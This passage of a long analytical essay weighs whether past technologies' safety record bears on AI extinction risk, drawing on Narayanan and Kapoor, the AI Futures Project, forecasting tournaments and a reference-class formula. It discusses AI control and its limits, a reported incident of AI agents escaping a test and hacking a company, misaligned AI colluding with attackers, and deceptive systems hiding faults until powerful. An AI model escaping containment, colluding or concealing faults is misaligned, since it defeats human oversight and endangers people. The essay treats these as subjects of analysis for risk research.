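They also recall two earlier attempts to restrict dangerous information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress later passed a narrower version, which applied to people who knowingly helped with a crime. The government also imposed export controls on encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to communicate, and later dropped most of them. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping. These are good examples of restrictions that would have done a lot of harm, but neither technology could have killed millions of people, so they show little about what a government should do when a technology could.

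The example of computer worms is most doubtful as a guide to biological attacks. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and then has to be given to billions of people. Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose to stop biological attacks earlier, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. They argue that AI may make the knowledge easier to get, but that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

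Resilience also has to be in place before it can help. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan described the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks this way: "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor sound less confident in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, where they say that society systematically underinvests in this kind of protection. They cite a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory pathogen capable of killing 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. They add that since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have recommended improvements, but governments never carried out most of them. They think this is because voters reward relief after a disaster more than preparation before one.

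This concession weakens the inference from past to future. The history of worms shows that defenders can catch up when software companies have strong commercial reasons to try. It is weaker evidence that hospitals, schools and health ministries will catch up, since Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe them as poorly defended or underfunded.

### Military uses and nuclear weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor are open about what their sample excludes. They leave out military AI, which they say worries them, and reject the common comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. For accidents with otherwise benign AI systems, they prefer the comparison to nuclear power.

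Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a country that builds a bomb threatens its rivals, who then want bombs of their own. Unsafe reactors mostly endanger the country that runs them, so its rivals have no reason to copy it, and no race to build them took place. If anything, they write, the public in many countries reacted so strongly against nuclear power that the industry never reached its potential. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is a partial exception, since fallout crossed much of Europe and some Welsh farmers faced restrictions on selling sheep until 2012. But the Soviet Union suffered by far the most, and no country set out to imitate it.

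This is therefore a fair comparison for civilian accidents. It becomes misleading only when someone uses the resulting history as reassurance about extinction. The sample includes boilers, mines, aircraft and reactors but leaves out nuclear weapons, which governments built to destroy cities. Nuclear weapons have also been contained quite differently. No inspector made their owners liable for the damage of a nuclear war. They have not been used in war since 1945 because of deterrence, treaties, the judgement of officers who doubted false warnings, and probably some luck.

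The one success in containing nuclear weapons came from nonproliferation. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade, and today nine do. So governments contained the most dangerous technology of the last century by restricting access to it, which is the approach Narayanan and Kapoor advise against for AI. Their answer about uranium may be right, but it relies on AI being different from earlier technologies, which weakens an argument from history.

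The AI Futures Project doubts that discussions of arms races can set military uses aside. The most advanced American AI comes from companies such as OpenAI and Google, and the armed forces depend on them. A government that fears falling behind China militarily may therefore refuse to restrict civilian AI as well. If so, the regulators who are supposed to make AI companies bear the cost of accidents could lose political support for reasons unrelated to accidents. Steamboat owners in the 1850s could not oppose boiler inspections on military grounds.

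### Speculative risk and the asteroid

Narayanan and Kapoor have no past accidents to cite for a system that turns against its makers' intentions on a catastrophic scale. They call this risk speculative, meaning that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge and more evidence could resolve it. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path already determined whether it would hit, and the 2% reflected only how roughly astronomers had measured that path. Within weeks, more measurements reduced the probability to almost zero.

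Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and researchers could find out whether it is. They contrast this with an analyst's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is 10%. Most of the uncertainty there comes from decisions that people have not yet made, so further research would not remove it. They count catastrophic misalignment as speculative because the argument for it rests on assumptions about how AI systems will work. In a well-known version, a machine with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers can find out whether the systems that companies actually build would behave like that.

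A speculative risk can still be likely enough to take seriously. The 2% risk of an impact by YR4 was speculative, and astronomers pointed the best telescopes at the asteroid. The case for insuring against an impact would have been the same whether the 2% came from poor measurements or from chance. The source of the uncertainty does affect what to do next, because if the measurements are poor, it is worth looking harder at an asteroid before launching anything at it. Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a major goal and to fund research on its risks.

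But astronomers knew which measurements would show whether the asteroid would hit Earth, and they were certain to have the answer years before 2032. Misalignment researchers have no agreed measurement that would settle their question, and nobody knows when they would need one by.

The AI Futures Project objects that the distinction doesn't hold up. Nuclear war is supposed to be the risk with a proper probability, but forecasters on Metaculus disagree widely about the chance of one before 2050. A quarter of them put it below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. Someone who knew the future would put each risk at either 0% or 100%, and unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could also determine whether a nuclear war happens. The Project also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor treat the erosion of social trust by AI as a serious risk, although nobody can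 be sure whether AI will weaken trust or strengthen it.

This objection shows that the difference is one of degree, and Alexander and his colleagues accept that AI is the harder case. But part of the distinction still holds, because everyone agrees that thousands of warheads exist and that a launch order would work, while people still dispute whether AI could do what the paperclip story requires.

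They also object that setting such risks aside would be a mistake even if the category made sense. They cite a column by Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020, which described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that most of the world does not change quickly most of the time, and that a pandemic required assumptions nobody had yet confirmed. Cowen leaned towards the growthers, who turned out to be right. Alexander and his colleagues acknowledge that other alarms were false, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. They ask only that people who are very uncertain not act as if they were sure of being safe.

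Narayanan and Kapoor never tell policymakers to ignore speculative risks, and Alexander and his colleagues concede that they are inferring this advice. The essay recommends measures that would help whichever side is right, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting. The AI Futures Project supports several of the same measures. The dispute matters most when a policy would reduce one danger but worsen another. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting open models would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still cautiously promote open models and be ready to change course.

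### Control without alignment

If catastrophic misalignment turns out to be possible, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on control. They borrow most of their methods from older engineering, such as fail-safes, which put a machine into a safe state when it malfunctions, and the rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access it needs. Stock markets provide a precedent. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced curbs that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast, which did not require changing the trading programs' goals.

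The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, mainly because it buys time, but expects it to fail against a much more capable AI. It illustrates this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which your enemy either is or isn't Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A good password will probably be enough against anyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. Intelligence agencies therefore don't rely on passwords alone, and also try to make sure that their own employees aren't working for the enemy. Using AI for defence has the same weakness, because the defender's system might strike a deal with the attacker's if it is misaligned too.

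The analogy assumes that AI will become as formidable as Mossad relative to the people controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this because they compare AI with people who use AI. The history of trading curbs can't settle the disagreement, since the trading programs in 2010 were not trying to evade them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about control. In their September 2025 guide, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked another company, Narayanan and Kapoor called control "not a solved problem" in the newsletter's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They maintain that known methods would have prevented that attack, but they say control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies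 and governments invest enough in it. They also say AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

### Harm that leaves nobody to recover

Liability eventually worked as a remedy in the mines, but it is weaker against very large disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it would owe. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year, a thousandth of the damage. An owner who cares only about money would spend at most $100 million a year to remove the risk.

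Narayanan and Kapoor write that, in cybersecurity, markets are bad at pricing rare, extreme losses, and that the insurance market Lloyd's has warned that losses from cyberattacks could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb. In their 2025 essay they also imagine a company so large that it "might take down civilization with it", in which case it would be little comfort that careless companies eventually go bankrupt. Their remedy is to prevent any company from becoming that powerful. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to award or receive damages. The company's managers would die too, which gives them a strong reason to avoid it, but only if they believe the risk is real.

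Recovery has a similar limit, because every harm in Narayanan and Kapoor's sample left survivors who could investigate, pass laws and try again. Congress needed two attempts to regulate steamboats and several to regulate coal mines. The AI Futures Project wants to be ready for a world in which people get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". If we live in that world, the coal mines are a worrying precedent, since the law with mandatory fines came more than 60 years after the worst year for deaths.

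People can also learn from failures that kill nobody. NORAD changed its equipment after the false missile warnings, and AI companies tightened their controls after the agents' attack in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to fail visibly in this way, like the paperclip robot in their example. If so, the past would be relevant even to extinction, because institutions would be correcting minor faults of the same kind as the fatal one. This would not hold if a deceptive system hid the fatal fault until it had power.

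Supporters of resilience can accept this limit. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) favours spreading AI widely so that defenders have it too, and says that every technology ever invented has caused damage. When an interviewer asked what evidence would change his mind, he said he would change it if he came to believe that an AI model could, by itself, pose a material risk of extinction.

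## Forecasting tournaments and the reasons forecasters gave

Naam did not say how high a probability of extinction he would count as material. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The organisers defined extinction in advance, and the forecasters explained their estimates in writing. Skilled forecasters usually start by asking how often something has happened before, so their explanations are a good place to look for appeals to the safety record of electricity and computing.

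### How the tournament worked

Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. The experts had worked or published on threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's work. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. Each team also wrote a shared document giving the strongest argument for its median forecast, along with reasons for going higher or lower.

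For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposed for judgements that nobody can check in time, such as the probability of extinction by 2100. Each forecaster gives a probability and also guesses what the other superforecasters and experts will say. The closer the guesses are to the real figures, the higher the score. For example, a forecaster might guess 0.5% for the typical superforecaster and 2% for the typical expert, when the real figures are 0.38% and 3%. The method rewards honest effort only if thinking harder brings people closer to the truth and forecasters have no better way of guessing what others will say. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

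In the tournaments, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubted that anything in recorded history would count even as a catastrophe, because the Mongol conquests and the Black Death killed people over decades. No past technology has crossed either threshold, so forecasters had no such failures to count.

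The medians in the first two rows below come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The quartiles come from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

| Probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe (median) | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction (median) | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction (lower quartile) | Close to zero | 0.25% |
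| AI causes extinction (upper quartile) | 1% | 12% |

A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The disagreement was just as wide when the organisers ignored credentials. The median was 7.5% among the most worried third of forecasters and 0.01% among the least worried third.

The superforecasters did not treat AI as an ordinary technology. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). On these medians, roughly one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. Alexander suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

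Forecasters who gave low estimates still thought the risk from AI deserved attention. When the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, among the threats, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when dividing an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these threats.

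### What the teams wrote

Hadshar's account sorts the teams' arguments about AI and quotes from what they wrote. None of the passages she quotes from arguments for low estimates mentions electricity or the printing press. One team did cite the history of computing, but in support of higher estimates. It reported that some members had looked at how much data processing had improved over the previous 78 years, the same span that remained until 2100. They reasoned that even a fraction of that improvement would produce far more powerful machines within a couple of decades.

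The closest thing to an appeal to the record came from a team discussing how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. Some members considered this very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". The organisers had set a clear threshold, but the team did not say which past cases the base rate came from and did not calculate anything.

Another team pointed to people's "proven ability to adapt to massive changes in conditions" and to how widely they are spread over the Earth. This argument from resilience draws on the whole of human history and is relevant to a disaster that unfolds slowly enough for people to adapt. Its weakness is that an AI might deliberately seek out survivors, which past droughts, plagues and wars did not do.

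Several teams cited past alarms, mostly about when AI would arrive. They wrote that earlier predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, had failed, and one team named the inventor Ray Kurzweil. These failures are real and make up a sample of sorts, but nobody calculated how many predictions had failed or by how much. They are also evidence about timing, and someone who is wrong about the year in which a dangerous machine will appear can still be right that it will be dangerous.

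Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, says in an account quoted by Alexander that sceptics in the discussions remembered technologies that had done less than their enthusiasts predicted, for example for economic growth. His example is the internet. The sceptics inferred that people who forecast the largest effects from a new technology tend to be wrong. They were arguing that AI would matter less than people claimed, which is different from arguing that powerful technologies have turned out to be safe.

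Forecasters who gave low estimates mostly argued that extinction would be hard to cause. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted peoples, while the threshold for extinction was 5,000 survivors. Another argued that an AI at war with its rivals would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers than the world's raccoons. Teams also expected that armies would fight back, governments would regulate AI, and nobody would give an AI sole control of nuclear weapons. Some thought AI research would need a new breakthrough before extinction became a concern.

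Other forecasters answered that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or could kill people as a side effect. One imagined an AI that lowered the amount of oxygen in the air to stop metal from rusting, which would kill people in remote villages too.

The argument about survivors is a good one, but it relies heavily on the threshold set for extinction. It explains why the superforecasters' estimate falls from 2.13% for a catastrophe to 0.38% for extinction. It gives no reason to think that AI will not kill 800 million people. A reader who quotes the 0.38% as a verdict on whether AI is safe leaves out the higher estimate for a catastrophe.

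Some forecasters may have had technology's safety record in mind without writing it down. But deriving an estimate of 0.38% from that record alone would require well over a hundred trouble-free inventions, and none of the quoted teams lists even ten.

There is some indirect evidence that the forecasters did not simply project past safety forwards. The organisers asked in what year humans would become extinct, and Williams reports a median answer of the year 15,000 from the superforecasters and 6261 from the experts. If the risk were the same in every century, a 50% chance of extinction by the year 15,000 would imply a risk of about 0.5% per century, or 0.4% for the 78 years up to 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk from all causes over those 78 years was 1%. For the experts, the same calculation gives 1.3%, and their median estimate was 6%.

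Both groups therefore expected this century to be more dangerous than the average later century, though the comparison is rough because it uses median answers to different questions. Williams reports that the teams argued about whether humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a short and unusually risky period, and how much of the danger comes from technology.

### Why the two groups could not agree

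The tournament was supposed to bring participants' views closer together, but it mostly failed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. According to the abstract of the main report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the most pressing practical question is why neither group was moved by the other's estimates of extinction from AI.

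So the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through the effective altruism movement, which has long worked on risks to humanity's survival.

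For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe", which is broader than extinction. It also included a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

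The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that AI had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, so the sceptics may not have caused the fall.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that people can answer fairly soon and whose answers would change someone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative crux with a sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to about 3.4%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to about 0.4%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates must average 1%, since otherwise she should have changed her estimate already.

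The best crux shared by both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

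The disagreement was mainly about what would happen later. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to surpass people in every respect, and they thought few of the goals an AI might have would lead it to kill everyone. They also thought killing everyone would remain hard even for an advanced AI, and they had more faith in society's response.

The two groups had different ideas of what normally happens. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the sceptics were "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly", which made a rapid extinction seem unlikely to them. The sceptics also tended to see technology as the main source of human progress, with a good record overall. The concerned participants started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them.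 Alexander had contrasted the same two histories in his reply to Cowen a few weeks before the project began.

The sceptics' assumption about how quickly things usually change is the closest the tournament rationales come to an appeal to the safety record of earlier technologies. It is looser than a count of inventions, because it covers the world in general and nobody attached a rate to it. A rule about the usual pace of change is also of little use for judging exceptions, such as an extinction.

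Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. But the sceptics' median year for AI displacing humans as the main force that decides the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics therefore expected the technology to be invented but thought it would take centuries to transform the world, much longer than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

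Over a thousand years, the two groups' forecasts were close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, a halving of the population or very low levels of well-being. The sceptics, then, thought slow change would mostly postpone the danger. Their 0.12% estimate does not show that they considered AI harmless.

Many of them did not think 0.12% was reassuring either. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no difference for policy between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

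### How much weight the numbers can bear

Alexander's own estimate of extinction from AI was 33%, and the superforecasters' was nearly a hundred times lower, so he had good reason to take the tournament seriously. He looked for ways to dismiss the result and rejected some of them. He did not think bad incentives explained it, because most of the prize money was for other things, such as good arguments and forecasts of smaller events. He also did not think the participants were foolish. On global warming, and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, both groups used past data sensibly and reached similar answers. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or a takeover by AI.

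That pattern matters for the appeal to the safety record because superforecasters are good at finding a suitable base rate and adjusting it. They differed most from the experts on the questions where suitable base rates were hardest to find.

Alexander was less impressed by the discussions. He thought a couple of months, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time for people new to the subject. He still lowered his own estimate to 20–25% out of respect for the participants' track records. McCluskey said he had not noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament, and that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He had helped one sceptic, who thought AI could never understand causality, by pointing him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

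The 2023 project partly addresses his complaint about time. Its participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on AI alone and could summarise each other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly changed. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from ignorance of the other side's arguments.

The choice of participants is a harder problem. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who fear for humanity's survival are more likely to study the subject and to accept an invitation to forecast it. Experts also dropped out much more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusual in other ways. Only 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction, so their median of 3% is imprecise.

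The superforecasters were a selected group too. Some participants complained afterwards that the organisers had been lax about who qualified, and one remembered a teammate who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever be born. But a few careless answers out of 88 would barely shift the median.

How a question is asked can affect estimates even more than who answers it. In the institute's survey of the public, the typical estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of rare events, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. A member of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, since experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had checked. The participants' background material listed seven earlier estimates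 of the risk from AI, and four of them were 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind, but argue that governments should ignore its numbers. They point out that the forecasters' written rationales lack quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. Forecasters speculated that an AI could talk its operators into giving it control, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or leave for outer space and not bother people. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation but consider it no better than anyone else's.

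The passages that Hadshar quotes support them. But the objection applies equally to the low and high estimates. Someone who rejects the experts' 3% because no model produced it can't rely on the superforecasters' 0.38%, which came from the same kind of reasoning.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a forecaster's track record can't stand in for a model when events are very rare. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The second forecaster exaggerates some risks ten-thousandfold. But because such events hardly ever happen and ordinary ones dominate the score, showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

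Waiting until 2100 won't do much to show which estimate was better either. If humanity survives AI, a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% will have given survival a probability of 99.62%, and one who put it at 3% will have given survival 97%. The evidence will favour the lower estimate by a factor of less than 1.03.

There is also weak evidence for the lower figures, because people who did best at guessing other participants' answers tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on that measure, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of five people, it was 0.24%. Hadshar points out that the method is new and that nobody knows whether it identifies people who are right about the distant future. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and they are a small community whose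 members have talked to one another a lot.

### How the forecasts about AI turned out

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, counting each date as a separate question. Several of the 38 were about AI. Three asked how well the best AI model would do on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. Another asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That happened in July 2025.

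The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
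| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but a 2023 leak suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million. These errors count as fewer than they appear to, because nearly all of them come from one development, the rapid improvement of large language models.

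Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

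The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly.

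The sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly works well for most questions, but it did badly on AI. Whether that failure matters for the low estimates of extinction risk depends on what those estimates relied on.

Teams in the tournament had argued that AI was overhyped and that present methods would stall without a breakthrough, and a gold medal in mathematics counts against both claims. But a survey after the tournament suggests that these claims explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimates. Hadshar reports that the 78 superforecasters who answered it gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070, their median rose to 1%. That is more than four times as high, but still well below the 6% that the experts gave on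 the same assumption.

A superforecaster who has become certain that AGI is coming can still put the risk of extinction at 1% without contradiction. How well a computer does at mathematics doesn't affect the argument about remote villages and the Sahara. It also doesn't affect the belief that AI will need centuries to transform the world, since tests measure what a model can do and not what people do with it.

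The superforecasters' errors about AI progress still matter. Faster progress leaves less time for the laws, safeguards and research that the sceptics were counting on. The errors also give the superforecasters a reason to be less sure of their views on AI in general, and even a modest doubt can raise a very low estimate by a large proportion. Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the experts understand AI better and that their 3% figure is therefore right. Her estimate rises from 0.38% to about 0.64% (90% of 0.38% plus 10% of 3%), an increase of about two thirds. If she thinks the experts are as likely as not to be right, it rises to about 1.7%.

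The accuracy results don't show how large that doubt should be. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and found that the more accurate participants were about as worried about the long-term risks as the others. All of the correlations between accuracy and worry were close to zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute expects to settle the next batch of questions in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, so the superforecasters' accuracy would suffer more if AI keeps improving quickly.

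Both sides in the 2023 project already expected powerful AI this century, but one side put the probability that it would end in catastrophe about 170 times higher than the other did. An early date for AGI would therefore leave their disagreement about the danger roughly unchanged.

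## Estimates that count past inventions

None of the forecasters' arguments that Hadshar quotes counts past inventions, but one study does. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the full version of his 2023 work on reference classes, Zach Freitas-Groff asked how likely superhuman AI would be to cause human extinction if the only evidence were the history of technology. He stated a rule for choosing his sample, and his average estimate was 3.9% for the first 50 years after such an AI appears.

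He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise and thinks this figure is too high. But readers can check each step, which they can't do with most appeals to the safety record.

### Choosing the inventions

Freitas-Groff started with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He kept an invention only if he could think of a scenario in which it risked a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Without such a rule, adding a few hundred harmless inventions to the list could push the estimate close to zero.

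He counted these "threatening" inventions in three ways:

- **By invention:** every threatening invention counts separately.
- **By category:** similar inventions count once, so that an improved version of a weapon does not add to the total.
- **By projection:** he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies have plausible claims of extinction risk attached to them, and applied that share to past technologies.

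The projection helps with hindsight bias. People who know that dynamite did not end the world may find it hard to imagine how it could have, while people judging today's emerging technologies don't know how those will turn out. The method assumes, however, that past technologies looked threatening about as often as current ones do.

The sample would be smaller still if it included only inventions that serious scientists feared at the time. *On AI Doom*, a newsletter essay, argues that scientifically serious worries about human extinction began with nuclear weapons. If so, the sample would include only nuclear weapons and perhaps a few later technologies.

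### The formula

Suppose every threatening invention has the same unknown chance of causing extinction. Before looking at any cases, Freitas-Groff assumed only a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for an unknown probability. This prior, written Beta(0.5, 0.5), works like adding half an extinction and half a survival to the real cases. The estimate is the number of extinctions divided by the total number of cases. With no real cases, that is 0.5 divided by 1, or 50%.

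Each invention that humanity has survived adds one survival to the total and no extinctions. After *n* of them, the estimate is

0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

Nine harmless inventions therefore give 0.5 divided by 10, or 5%.

Freitas-Groff also calculated how high the true risk could be without making our survival look like a fluke. If each invention carries a risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* of them in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times. He looked for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 1%, which is

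1 − 0.01^(1/n).

For nine inventions this comes to 40%. If each of the nine had a 40% chance of killing everyone, we would survive them all about one time in a hundred.

His estimate of 5.0% and the matching upper figure of 40% both imply that he counted nine inventions. The table gives all three of his fifty-year results and the number of inventions each implies.

| Way of counting | Inventions or categories | Estimated risk | Highest risk at the 1% level |
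|---|---|---|---|
| By invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| By category | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| By projection | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

Counting the same inventions separately instead of by category cuts the estimate to about an eighth. Gunpowder, dynamite and TNT, for example, could be three cases or one. The right choice depends on whether the cases are independent. If two explosives could only cause a catastrophe in the same way, surviving the second adds little to what people learned from surviving the first. If the 81 inventions are versions of nine ideas, the record is closer to nine cases than to 81.

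The formula also assumes that every invention carried the same risk. The risks surely differed, but the estimate still works as an average if AI is no more likely to be dangerous than the other inventions on the list. A record of 80 harmless explosives helps predict whether the next explosive will be harmless, but it provides very little evidence about a new virus.

Timing is another difficulty. Freitas-Groff repeated the calculation for the first ten years after an invention, and the implied counts rise to 91, 10 and about 7.5, presumably because more recent inventions have passed a ten-year test than a fifty-year one. The estimate by category is 4.5% for ten years and 5.0% for fifty. The formula contains no information about when a disaster would happen, which is why these estimates, read literally, put nearly all of the danger in the first decade. An invention can also pass the test and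 still be dangerous. Nuclear weapons had existed for 50 years in 1995 and could still cause a catastrophe.

### Applying the formula to the essays

The essays by Cowen, Bhidé and Andreessen contain no calculation of this kind, so such a calculation can't be used to find errors in them. But it shows what readers could conclude if they treated the usual lists as base rates. The last column of the next table gives the highest risk that would leave at least a 5% chance of surviving the whole list, which is a looser test than Freitas-Groff's.

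| Sample | Number of cases | Estimated risk | Highest risk at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and computing | 2 | 17% | 78% |
| Bhidé's gradual technologies | 7 | 6% | 35% |
| Dossier's moral panics | 9 | 5% | 28% |
| Alexander's "perhaps a hundred" inventions | 100 | 0.5% | 3% |

Electricity and computing are only two cases, too few to rule out even a high extinction risk from each invention. Their safety record is compatible with a 78% risk each, because humanity would then have a 22% chance of surviving one and about a 5% chance of surviving both.

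The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.38%. The formula gives an estimate that low after about 131 harmless inventions. Ruling out every risk above 0.38% at the 5% level takes about 787, all independent and comparable with AI. As in safety tests of self-driving cars, the number of trouble-free trials needed is roughly three times the number in which one failure would be expected.

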